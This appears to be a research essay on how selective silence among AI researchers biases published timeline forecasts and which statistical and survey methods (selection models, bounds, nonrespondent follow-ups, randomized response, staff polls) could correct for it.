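Here u stands for everything else that affects a person's forecast, and v for everything else that affects their willingness to speak. If u and v are negatively correlated, people who expect AI unusually early for someone with their traits tend to be unusually willing to speak.

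The model usually assumes that u and v follow a bell curve. In a group where a share p of people speak, this implies

average published forecast = true average + κσ × φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / p

where κ is the correlation between u and v, σ is the standard deviation of u, and φ and Φ are the height of the standard bell curve and the area under it to the left of a point. The last factor is 2.42 if 2 percent of the group speak, 1.40 if 20 percent do, and zero if everyone does.

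An analyst starts with a full list of experts, such as everyone who published at a conference, and estimates how their traits affect their chance of speaking. This requires knowing who was silent but not what they think. The analyst then measures how published forecasts change as the chance of speaking rises, and uses the formula to estimate what the average forecast would be if everyone spoke.

Suppose that busy press offices at some universities persuade 20 percent of AI researchers there to speak publicly, while only 2 percent speak at other universities. Suppose also that researchers at both kinds of university have the same views on average. If published forecasts average 14 years at the universities with busy press offices and 10 years at the others, the four-year gap comes from selection. The selection factor is 1.40 when 20 percent speak and 2.42 when 2 percent do, a difference of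 1.02, so κσ is about −4 / 1.02, or −3.9. The true average is then 14 + 3.9 × 1.40, or about 19.5 years.

The press office makes this possible because it affects whether people speak but not what they believe. Without such a variable, the analyst can separate selection from real differences of opinion only by relying on the exact curve in the formula. That curve is correct only if the bell-curve assumption holds, which is doubtful for timelines because their distribution has a long late tail and some people say "never".

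A small mistake about the press offices would cause a larger one in the analyst's estimate. If researchers at universities with busy press offices expected AI two years sooner than researchers elsewhere, the gap due to selection would be six years instead of four. The true average forecast at the other universities would then be about 24 years, nearly five years later than the analyst estimated.

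It is hard to find a convincing variable for AI researchers. These are some candidates:

| What might make a researcher more likely to speak | Why it may also be related to their timeline |
|---|---|
| A busy university press office | Richer universities may attract different researchers and give them more computing power |
| Living near many technology journalists | The same cities have leading laboratories and many people who expect AI soon |
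| Fluent English | Survey respondents who studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier |
| Being highly cited, which attracts interview requests | The 2023 AI Impacts survey found no significant relationship, but could have missed a seven-year difference |
| A permanent job | People with permanent jobs are older and may have trained before deep learning succeeded |
| An employer that lets staff speak freely | People choose their employers, and laboratory staff see unreleased results |

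Citations may be the best of these, because there is some survey evidence that they have little to do with timelines. But that evidence comes from people who chose to answer a survey, and highly cited researchers were less likely to answer.

A sudden rule change might work better. If a law ended confidentiality agreements at every AI company on the same day, an analyst could compare what staff published before and after. Their views might have changed in the meantime, so the analyst would also need a comparison group that the law didn't affect, such as academics, and would have to assume that both groups' views were changing at the same pace.

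Medical statisticians have adapted Heckman's model to account for unpublished studies. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* that researchers have found it difficult to estimate all of the adapted model's parameters at once. Many therefore try several assumptions about how many studies are missing and report how the result changes.

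### Stock analysts who drop companies

The closest precedent for correcting experts' forecasts comes from brokerage firms' stock analysts, who predict companies' earnings. Their forecasts are too high on average. One explanation in the Research Foundation of CFA Institute's *Security Analyst Independence* (2004) is that analysts forecast truthfully, but only for companies they like.

The main evidence comes from *Self-selection and analyst coverage* (McNichols and O'Brien, 1997). *The Trouble with Good News* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1997) reports that the study included 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms, who covered 3,774 companies. The analysts tended to start covering a company when they had good news about it and to stop when they had bad news. They were also slower to deliver bad news, with a median time of 127 days for downgrades and 98 days for upgrades.

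The companies' later results suggest that the analysts meant what they said, and that those who stopped covering a company had noticed real weakness in it. Return on equity, a measure of profit relative to shareholders' investment, was highest for companies that analysts had just added, lower for those they already covered, lower again for those they dropped, and lowest for those that nobody in the sample covered.

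Stock analysts' reasons for silence resemble some that AI researchers might have. Analysts rely on a company's managers for information, and those managers may hire the analyst's employer for banking work. Good news also has a larger audience, because anyone can buy a stock but few people other than its owners want to sell it.

Hayes and Levine (2000), in *An Approach to Adjusting Analysts' Consensus Forecasts for Selection Bias*, tried to correct this bias. They assumed that analysts' forecasts for a company follow a bell curve with part cut off. They then estimated the mean of the complete curve by maximum likelihood, which means finding the curve that makes the published forecasts most probable.

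For example, suppose analysts' views of a company's earnings per share have a mean of $2.00 and a standard deviation of $0.50, and those with views below $1.75 don't publish. About 31 percent of the analysts are silent, and the published forecasts have a mean of about $2.25 and a standard deviation of $0.35. The forecasts also stop abruptly at $1.75 instead of thinning out as they do at the top. With enough forecasts, a researcher can use this lopsided shape to work back to the original mean of $2.00 without knowing how many analysts were silent.

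Hayes and Levine's estimates of earnings were more accurate and less biased than the mean or median of the published forecasts. This is encouraging, but they compared their estimates with what companies earned, not with what the silent analysts believed. If analysts had been exaggerating, an adjustment that lowered the consensus would also have made it more accurate, even if nobody had stayed silent.

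Experts may exaggerate. In a sample from 1983 to 1988 described by the Research Foundation of CFA Institute, analysts whose employers did banking business with a company were too optimistic by an average of 4.04 percent, compared with 2.80 percent for other analysts. A later study of 2,400 share offerings found no such difference in earnings forecasts, but did find one in forecasts of five-year growth.

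The adjusted estimates explained share price movements no better than the ordinary mean did. Hayes and Levine suggest that investors may not fully allow for analysts' incentives. If so, professional investors have some of the same trouble as the participants in Benjamin Enke's experiment, who often forgot about numbers they couldn't see.

Hayes and Levine's method would not help with the invented AI field. If the analyst assumes a bell curve with its late end cut off at 60 years, the latest published forecast, the estimated mean is still 11.2 years. The method relies on there being a point beyond which nobody speaks, but here a few people from every group speak, and the late forecasts are just rare. The true distribution also isn't a bell curve.

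Analysts' silence is also easier to detect than that of most AI researchers. Scherbina (2008), in *Suppressed Negative Information and Future Underperformance*, used the share of analysts who had stopped revising their annual forecasts to estimate how much bad news they were withholding. The measure predicted disappointing earnings. Someone could check which AI forecasters have stopped updating their timelines, but this would miss everyone who never published a timeline.

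Selective silence biases published forecasts more when experts disagree more. *Why the Stock Market May Underweight Bad News* (Scherbina, 2002), an early draft, found that published earnings forecasts were more over-optimistic when analysts disagreed more. Scherbina attributed this to pessimists staying silent. Meng's formula also implies this pattern, because the error is proportional to the standard deviation of everyone's forecasts. Experts disagree about AI timelines by decades, so even a modest link between what they forecast and whether they speak publicly could produce a large error.

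Anyone who adjusts for silence also has to know which side is staying quiet. The American Accounting Association reported data on about 9,000 financial analysts over 71 quarters. The analysts were more likely to lower their estimates of current earnings than to raise them (19.5 versus 13 percent), but more likely to raise their share-price targets and estimates of future earnings than to lower them (11.2 versus 9.3 percent). One possible reason is that companies like to beat forecasts of their current earnings, so analysts who want to please them hold back good news. If so, a correction that assumed missing pessimists would make the error worse. With AI timelines, people on both sides have plausible reasons to stay silent.

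### Learning from missing studies

Publication-bias models deal with the same problem in scientific journals, which often prefer striking results. Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, estimate how a study's result affects its chance of publication, which lets them give more weight to the kinds of results journals tend to leave out.

Projects that repeat published experiments can give clear evidence of how much journals favor statistically significant results. If researchers run an experiment twice, they are as likely to get a significant result followed by an insignificant one as the reverse. Suppose that a replication project reports every repeat, and finds 90 cases where only the original was significant and 3 where only the repeat was. Significant originals must then have been 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. We can't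 tell from this what share of all studies journals published, but the ratio is enough to correct the bias.

In the 2017 version of their paper, Andrews and Kasy estimated that significant results in experimental economics and psychology were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. In research on minimum wages, studies that found a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as those with insignificant results. For studies of deworming and children's weight, they estimated that insignificant results were more likely to be published, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no selection.

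The method is hard to apply to AI timelines. Repeating an experiment produces a new measurement of the same effect, but the only equivalent for a published forecast is to ask experts again, which would mean collecting new data.

Andrews and Kasy's other method does not need studies to be repeated. It compares small studies with large ones, assuming that the true effects are the same on average in both. Results from small studies should then be more scattered but otherwise similar, so unexpected gaps suggest that some results are missing. For forecasters, the nearest equivalent to study size is their stated uncertainty, but this is part of their opinion. Someone who is very unsure when AI will arrive may well have a later median, because timelines can stretch much further into the future than towards the present.

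Some statisticians check for publication bias by looking for a sudden jump in the number of published results just past the threshold for significance. A jump in AI forecasts at 2030 or 2050 would be much weaker evidence of selection bias, since people like round numbers.

Hu and colleagues mention a more promising method from medicine, which weights published results using registries of clinical trials, including trials that may never appear in a journal. A list of conference authors could similarly help identify researchers who have not commented publicly. But a finished trial has a result even if nobody publishes it, while many AI researchers may never have settled on a timeline, which would leave no forecast for a correction to recover. Few respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey had thought extensively about the question.

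### What the silent could be thinking

Manski's alternative is to calculate the full range of results that the missing answers could produce. Suppose that 15 percent of a field answers a survey and 60 percent of them expect AGI by 2040. They make up 9 percent of the whole field (0.15 × 0.60). If none of the 85 percent who didn't answer agree with them, the share for the whole field stays at 9 percent, and if all of them agree, it rises to 94 percent. *Interval Estimates of the US Immigrant Population* applies the same method to people who left a question about citizenship blank, counting them all first as born in the US and then as born abroad.

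The width of the range always equals the share of people who are missing. Inviting ten times as many people to a survey wouldn't narrow the range if the response rate stayed the same. As Manski and Tabord-Meehan explain, a random sample provides no information about the views of the people who don't respond.

When more than half of a field's forecasts are missing, the published ones put no limits on the median. If the silent 85 percent all expect AGI tomorrow, the median is tomorrow, and if they all expect it never to come, the median is never. The published forecasts limit the mean only if every forecast must fall within a known range. In the invented field, if that range is 3 to 60 years, the 42 published forecasts allow a mean anywhere from 3.3 to 58 years.

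Bounds can still prove that a minority holds a view. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 29 percent of the respondents asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion thought it was likely to be correct. The response rate was 15 percent, so even if no nonrespondent agreed, at least 4 percent of the whole field would hold that view, apart from sampling error. The low response rate is therefore not grounds for arguing that hardly any AI researchers take the idea seriously.

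An analyst can narrow the range by assuming a shape for the distribution of opinion or a limit on how strong the selection is. Hu and colleagues describe a worst-case limit on the error from Copas and Jackson, who assumed that results follow a bell curve. If 90 percent of forecasts were public and all were equally precise, the largest possible error in the mean would be about a fifth of a standard deviation, or four years in the invented field. If 4.2 percent were public, it would be about 2.1 standard deviations, or 44 years, which is too large to be useful.

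A limit on speaking rates is often easier to discuss. Let q be the share of respondents who hold a view, and suppose that no group is more than K times as likely to respond as another. The true share then lies between

q / (q + K(1 − q)) and Kq / (Kq + 1 − q)

If K is 2 and q is 60 percent, the range is 43 to 75 percent. The table shows this range for other values of K. It also shows the range for the mean of the invented field, calculated by giving late forecasts up to K times the weight of early ones, or the reverse. The last row repeats the bounds without a limit, for a response rate of 15 percent and forecasts between 3 and 60 years.

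| Largest ratio between speaking rates (K) | True share, if 60% of respondents hold the view | True mean, based on the 42 speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 11.2 years |
| 2 | 43–75% | 8.5–14.8 years |
| 3 | 33–82% | 7.2–17.6 years |
| 5 | 23–88% | 5.8–21.7 years |
| 10 | 13–94% | 4.5–27.4 years |
| No limit | 9–94% | 3.3–58 years |

The range for the mean includes the true 23.2 years only when K is about 6 or more, and the real ratio in the example was 10. An analyst who chose 3 would have reported a narrow range that excluded the true mean. The range in the "no limit" row is sure to include it but is too wide to tell us almost anything. In a seminar on his paper, Manski also explored the middle ground between making no assumptions and assuming that nonresponse is random.

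One such assumption is that we know the direction of the bias. If people who expect AI soon are at least as likely to speak as those who expect it later, the true mean can't be earlier than the visible one. With K at 10, the range would shrink from 4.5–27.4 years to 11.2–27.4. This is a strong assumption for AI timelines, because some people who expect AI soon also have reasons to stay silent.

The limit K has to come from somewhere, and surveys with a known answer are a useful guide. In May 2021, the Delphi–Facebook survey put the vaccination rate among US adults at 70 percent, when it was really 53. Vaccinated people must therefore have been over-represented by a factor of

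(0.70 / 0.30) / (0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 2.1

There was no obvious reason for this general health survey to attract people on one side of an argument. A limit of 2 would therefore be optimistic for a survey of AI timelines, and even more so for public statements, where people choose both whether to speak and what to speak about.

Some findings hold even with a fairly generous limit on K. In the survey, 29 percent of AI researchers found the explosion argument likely to be right. If K were 2, the share in the whole field would be between 17 and 45 percent. It would be a majority only if the other researchers had been more than 2.4 times as likely to answer, so this is reasonable evidence that most researchers did not think the argument was likely to be right.

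Forecast dates are more sensitive to this bias. If some experts are up to K times as likely as others to speak publicly, the median for the whole field lies between two percentiles of the published answers, 1/(1 + K) and K/(1 + K). When K is 3, these are the 25th and 75th percentiles. In Tom Adamczewski's analysis of the AI Impacts surveys, those percentiles for the chance of full automation by 2048 were about 1 and 60 percent, so the field's median could be almost anywhere in that range.

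## How could new data show what the silent experts think?

Researchers could survey a random sample of silent experts. Drawing names from a published list, such as a conference's author list, would avoid most of the filters on public commentary, because experts don't have to volunteer their views, nobody has to repeat them, and the survey can record "never" as easily as "2030". The sample would still miss people who never entered the field, and an author list would miss laboratory staff who don't publish. The larger problem is that most people invited won't respond.

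### Pursuing a random few

A survey team can choose some of the non-respondents at random and concentrate its remaining effort on them, instead of sending everyone another reminder. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) credits this method to the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, who introduced it in 1946.

Suppose a team writes to 1,000 AI researchers and 150 answer, with an average forecast of 20 years. The team picks 100 of the other 850 at random, telephones them and offers them more money. Seventy answer, with an average of 30 years. Those 70 represent all 850 people who ignored the first invitation, so the estimate for the whole group is

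0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 30 = 28.5 years

Simply pooling the 220 answers would give about 23 years, because the early respondents would count for far more than their share.

The estimate assumes that the 30 people who refused twice think like the 70 who answered the follow-up. Those 30 represent about 255 of the original 1,000. If their average forecast were 10 years, the true overall average would be 23.4 years, and if it were 60, it would be 36.2. That range is wide, but without the follow-up, the same two assumptions would have to cover all 850 non-respondents, and the range would be 11.5 to 54 years.

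The method loses some precision. Smith notes that the effective sample shrinks as each late answer has to represent more people. If forecasts vary as much as in the invented field of 1,000 experts, the 220 answers give about as much precision as 95 from a simple random sample, and the margin of error is about four years either way.

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, used this method in 2004. After about ten weeks, 2,171 people still hadn't answered but might be persuaded. The team pursued a random half of them for about ten more weeks and gave their answers double weight. People reached in this second phase were more likely than earlier respondents to have a college degree, a high income and a full-time job. They were also more likely to be Democrats, so even in a general household survey, people's politics were related to how hard they were to reach.

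Choosing at random whom to pursue matters because interviewers might otherwise concentrate on the people who seem easiest to persuade, who may resemble those who have already answered. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, a paper on business surveys, points out that random selection also lets researchers keep using ordinary measures of sampling error.

Persuading AI researchers to respond could be difficult. Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails to 28 people and got three answers. At that rate, the follow-up in the example would leave about 760 of the 1,000 unaccounted for instead of 255. Repeating the first approach more insistently may not be enough. In the National Survey of Family Growth, the second phase used different incentives and the most productive interviewers, and 40 percent of the people it pursued took part. These participants included more older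 people, while the first phase had attracted more teenagers.

Payment might persuade some of the silent experts to respond. AI Impacts puts the cost of paying its respondents at about $100,000, enough to offer $1,000 each to 100 people who had refused. But high payments don't guarantee a high response rate. In METR (2026), a survey of technical workers about their use of AI, about 70 percent of participants received payment, averaging $200, yet only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded.

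A follow-up would also show how many people refuse because of their opinions. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting this might explain about 10 percent of refusals, though Katja Grace thinks the figure is probably lower. In the example, 10 percent would be 85 people. If they expected AI 30 years later than everyone else, leaving them out would make the average about two and a half years too early.

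### What do your colleagues think?

Researchers can also learn about people they never reach by asking those people's acquaintances. For *Asking about social circles improves election predictions* (2018), Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues surveyed people before the 2016 US presidential election. Respondents estimated what percentage of the friends, relatives, colleagues and other acquaintances they had been in touch with during the past month would vote, and what percentage of those voters would choose each candidate.

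The answers predicted the candidates' overall vote shares better than respondents' own voting intentions, but were worse at predicting the gap between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. In one of the two polls, they picked the right winner in 77 percent of states, compared with 61 percent for people's own intentions. In France in 2017, they did better on every measure of error. *Asking about social circles improves election predictions even with many political parties* (2022) reports further successes in the Netherlands and Sweden. According to Galesic (2020), the method wrongly suggested that Trump might narrowly win the Electoral College in the 2020 US election, but its average error across states was lower than that of the usual question.

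The estimates improve partly because each respondent describes many people. In one of the 2016 polls, the standard error for Clinton's share fell from 1.22 to 0.78 points, about the same drop as from making the sample 2.4 times larger. People may also be willing to say that their friends support an embarrassing candidate when they wouldn't admit to supporting that candidate themselves.

For AI forecasts, the main attraction is that these questions could reduce the bias in who answers. Suppose that 40 percent of a field expects AGI by 2035, and that these people are twice as likely as the others to answer a survey. They will make up 57 percent of respondents. Now suppose the survey asks about colleagues instead. If half the colleagues of people with early timelines also have early timelines, and a third of everyone else's colleagues do, the average answer is

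0.57 × 50% + 0.43 × 33% ≈ 43 percent

This is only three points too high, instead of 17. The improvement depends on people with different views working together. If 80 percent of the colleagues of people with early timelines also had early timelines, but only 13 percent of everyone else's colleagues did, the estimate would be 51 percent. Galesic and colleagues warn that reports from a biased sample will probably remain biased, and found that some social circles were quite uniform. Just after the 2016 election, Trump voters said that on average 77 percent of their contacts agreed with them.

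People also have to know what their colleagues privately think. If half the researchers with early timelines hid them and their colleagues assumed they had late ones, the 43 percent in the example would fall to about 21 percent. *Consider chilling out in 2028* describes the opposite problem, in which its author had heard so many very early dates that later ones seemed rare.

Colleagues' reports would probably be more useful at the leading laboratories than at universities. The laboratory researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed described regular internal discussions of AI improving itself, which their leaders encouraged. One said that even colleagues who didn't believe in AGI took part. By contrast, one participant said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

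Even in an open laboratory, people who expect slow progress may find it easier to stay quiet. If they do, and people with early timelines stay quiet in universities, colleagues' reports will make the two places look more different than they are. Researchers could check for this by anonymously polling nearly everyone in a few departments and teams, then comparing the beliefs people report with the beliefs their colleagues attribute to them.

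### Surprisingly popular answers

Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist, has developed two methods that ask people to predict everyone else's answers. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes the newer one. Each person answers a question and then estimates how many others will give each answer. The researchers choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

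One of their example questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people assume it is Philadelphia and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the right answer expect most others to get it wrong. Suppose 35 percent answer no, but people predicted, on average, that only 20 percent would. "No" is then the surprisingly popular answer, even though most people answer yes. PsyPost reports that the real answers followed this pattern.

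The researchers also tested the method on general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and estimates of art auction prices. It made 21.3 percent fewer errors than simple majority voting and 24.2 percent fewer than voting weighted by confidence, according to MIT News.

However, the method looks for the correct answer, while a survey of expert opinion is meant to measure what people believe. If 30 percent of AI researchers expected AGI by 2035, but researchers had predicted that only 20 percent would, "by 2035" would be surprisingly popular even though 70 percent of the field would not expect it. Unlike the answers about state capitals, the answers about AGI also can't be checked yet.

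The predictions could still be useful for studying silence. If researchers predicted that 20 percent of their colleagues had early timelines and the survey found 30 percent, that would suggest early timelines are more common than they seem from inside the field, perhaps because some people hide them. If researchers had predicted 50 percent, the same result would suggest early timelines are rarer than they seem, perhaps because the people who hold them talk more. But the predictions and the 30 percent both come from people who answered the survey, so the team would still need to follow up with those who didn't.

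Prelec's older method, the Bayesian truth serum of 2004, tries to make honesty pay. Respondents earn a score for their own answer, which for large surveys is

log(share who gave that answer / typical predicted share)

The typical prediction is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions. With natural logarithms, an answer scores about 0.41 if 30 percent give it and the typical prediction was 20 percent, and about −0.13 if 70 percent give it and the typical prediction was 80 percent. Respondents also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

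This rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone starts out believing that the share of researchers with early timelines is either 30 or 60 percent, with equal probability. A researcher with an early timeline should then think 60 percent is more likely, because more people would share their view in that case, and their best guess for the share becomes 50 percent. A researcher with a late timeline should guess about 41 percent. Each therefore expects their own view to be more common than people predict on average, so each expects to score best by telling the truth.

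The reasoning assumes that other respondents are also honest and start from similar beliefs. Respondents would also have to trust a formula that few of them will check. A small payment may still not persuade a researcher to reveal a timeline that could ruin their reputation. Truth serum helps mainly with misreporting, because it gives no incentive to experts who never open the survey.

### Hiding the answer from the person asking

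An anonymous poll is the simplest way to protect people who are afraid to state their views. It doesn't add any random error, but the survey team can't send reminders to people who haven't answered if nobody knows who has. An independent organisation could solve this by keeping a list of who has answered, separate from the answers. In a team of five people, a job title and a year of graduation may still be enough to identify someone. Anonymity also doesn't always persuade people to take part. Field and colleagues promised it and let participants review their quotations before publication, but most of the researchers they invited didn't take part.

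Randomized response protects people even from the researchers. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails honestly answer a question such as "Do you expect AGI by 2030?" A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal what any one person thinks, but the researchers know that about half the respondents were told to say it. If 65 percent say yes, the estimated share who expect AGI by 2030 is

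(0.65 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 30 percent

The coin roughly doubles the margin of error, because half the answers contain no information about AGI. Respondents can also bias the estimate by ignoring the coin. If a tenth of them always said no to avoid seeming alarmist, the share of yes answers would fall to 58.5 percent and the estimate to 17 percent.

A list experiment estimates how many respondents hold a sensitive view without asking any of them about it separately. Researchers give a random half of the respondents four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed a paper this month", and ask only how many are true. The other half see the same four plus "I expect AGI by 2030". If the first group reports an average of 2.0 true statements and the second 2.3, about 30 percent of respondents expect AGI by 2030. Anyone who answers "five" reveals that they hold the sensitive view, so at least one of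 the harmless statements should be false for almost everyone.

List experiments are very imprecise because the harmless statements add a lot of variation. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that 30 percent of respondents hold the sensitive view, that the number of harmless statements true for each person has a standard deviation of 1, and that this number is unrelated to their timeline.

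| Method | Margin of error with 1,000 respondents | Respondents needed to match 1,000 direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, anonymous or not | ±2.8 points | 1,000 |
| Randomized response with a coin | ±5.9 points | About 4,300 |
| List experiment with four harmless statements | ±13 points | About 21,000 |

A list experiment would need more respondents than AI Impacts had addresses for to match the precision of 1,000 direct answers. Randomized response is more practical. To find out whether fear affects answers at all, researchers could ask 1,000 people directly and another 1,000 with the coin. If the two estimates differed by more than about seven points, at least one of the methods would be distorting the answers. Similar estimates would suggest that few survey respondents are hiding their views, though people who refuse to answer could still be hiding theirs.

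### Polling the staff

Nobody seems to have used these techniques to measure timelines at the leading laboratories or at the organisations that test their models. There have been some informal polls. Nikola Jurkovic, while an intern at METR, reported that more than half of its employees had a median date for AGI before the end of 2030. He defined AGI as the ability to automate 95 percent of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023.

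Such a poll is attractive because METR's staff study AI's abilities professionally and may be franker with a colleague than with a journalist. They can also influence public opinion on timelines without publishing their own forecasts, through forecasters who defer to them, such as Ajeya Cotra.

But the result is hard to interpret. When a reader asked whether "more than half" meant all employees or only those who had answered, Jurkovic said his method "wasn't super robust" and his best guess was about 80 percent of employees. Another reader asked whether he had recorded people's medians or only whether they fell before 2030. If he recorded only whether they fell before 2030, the poll couldn't show how much the staff disagreed. A third reader disliked the definition because people disagree about how hard remote jobs are, and would have preferred a question about AI that substantially speeds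 up AI research.

In another poll, Nikola, apparently the same person, asked METR staff about the organisation's 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. On average, 12 respondents gave a 68 percent chance that the longest horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 10 gave a 29 percent chance that it would exceed 32 hours. He thought the sample was close to representative, but perhaps slightly more inclined to short timelines than other staff.

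Ten people are too few to show much about how a larger staff would answer. If their answers had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the 95 percent confidence interval around 29 percent would run from about 11 to 47. The interval would be narrower if the ten were most of the staff, but it still wouldn't account for differences between those who chose to answer and those who didn't. The forecasts were also conditional on METR still reporting a comparable figure at the end of the year, and respondents gave only about a 60 percent chance that the question would have a clear answer.

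This poll is also difficult to compare with other experts' forecasts. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a task AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. These figures are much lower than 16 hours, but a system can usually manage longer tasks if it only has to succeed half the time. To find out whether METR's staff were more optimistic than the panel, someone would have to ask both groups the same question.

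METR's larger survey shows how relying on personal contacts can affect a result. Its 349 participants, including METR's own staff, reported how much AI had increased the value of their work. METR's staff and their professional networks were far more likely to respond than the strangers it emailed. The staff also reported the smallest gains of any group METR examined, possibly because they knew of its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. A timelines survey that spread through personal contacts could also overrepresent a group with unusual opinions.

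AI companies already poll their employees about AI. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they used its models, recruiting them through internal channels and direct messages. Such surveys can affect important decisions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could easily replace entry-level researchers.

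Adding a question on timelines would be easy, but a company has an interest in the answers, and employees may wonder whether their managers will see them. METR would like to see its own survey repeated inside the major AI companies with a consistent method. If an outside organisation did the same for timelines and kept the individual answers, the results would be easier to trust. The organisation would also need a list of all relevant employees, because a poll on an internal message board would again attract volunteers.

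### Measuring who speaks

None of these methods alone shows how a person's view affects their chance of publishing it. To measure that, a survey has to ask each person what their timeline is, what they think about takeoff, and whether they have published either view.

The survey should first ask whether people have formed a view, so that researchers don't mistake a guess made on the spot for an unstated opinion. Those who have a view would give the chance of AGI by each of three years, the chance that it never arrives, and the chance that AI progress becomes ten times faster within two years of AGI. They would then say whether they had ever publicly stated a view on either subject under their own name, when they last did so, and what they thought at the time. Without that last question, someone who published a forecast of 2060 in 2019 but now expects 2032 would appear to have published an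 early forecast.

Researchers could calculate speaking rates from the answers. Suppose 1,500 people respond, and their field has the same views and speaking rates as the invented field in which early forecasters speak most. About 300 would expect AI in 3 years, and 30 of them would have published that view. Another 300 would expect it in 60 years, and 3 of them would have published that view. The estimated ratio of the first group's speaking rate to the second's would be 10, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 32.

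That interval is wide because it depends on three people, but researchers could narrow it without a larger survey. People who have published forecasts are easy to find, so researchers could list them first and interview a larger share of them than of the silent experts. In a field of 20,000 people, 840 would have published a forecast. Researchers could interview 400 of those and 1,100 silent experts, then weight the answers to match each group's share of the field. The interviews would include about 19 people who had published a forecast of 60 years, and the interval would narrow to about 6 to 17. An analyst could then use the measured ratio instead of guessing the limit K on how much speaking rates differ.

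The same data would show whether timelines and takeoff views have a combined effect on whether experts speak publicly. The researchers could sort people into four groups, by whether they expect AGI soon and whether they expect a fast takeoff, and calculate a speaking rate for each. If people with both alarming views spoke less often than people with only one, that would support the 2019 suggestion that they were keeping quiet. These groups would be smaller than the groups for timelines alone, so the takeoff results would be less precise.

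Non-response would still be a problem, but less serious for some purposes. If people who had published a forecast were twice as likely to answer the survey, whatever they believed, the measured speaking rates would all be about double the true rates. The ratio between them, which determines the bias, would hardly change. The ratio would be wrong if, for example, sceptics who had published were unusually willing to answer and silent sceptics were unusually unwilling. Following up with a random subset of non-respondents, both published and silent, would help to reveal this.

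The team would also have to decide what counts as publishing. A signed essay clearly counts, but podcast remarks and social media replies are less clear cases, and respondents may forget making them. The team could search for public statements by a random sample of respondents and compare the results with what those people reported. This would require knowing their names, so only people who agreed to be identified could take part.

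Even a perfect survey of working AI researchers would leave out the doubters who chose other careers. Interviewees at AI laboratories told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the laboratories. To measure this effect, a team would have to follow computer science students for several years, until some had joined AI laboratories and others had gone into other fields, such as databases.
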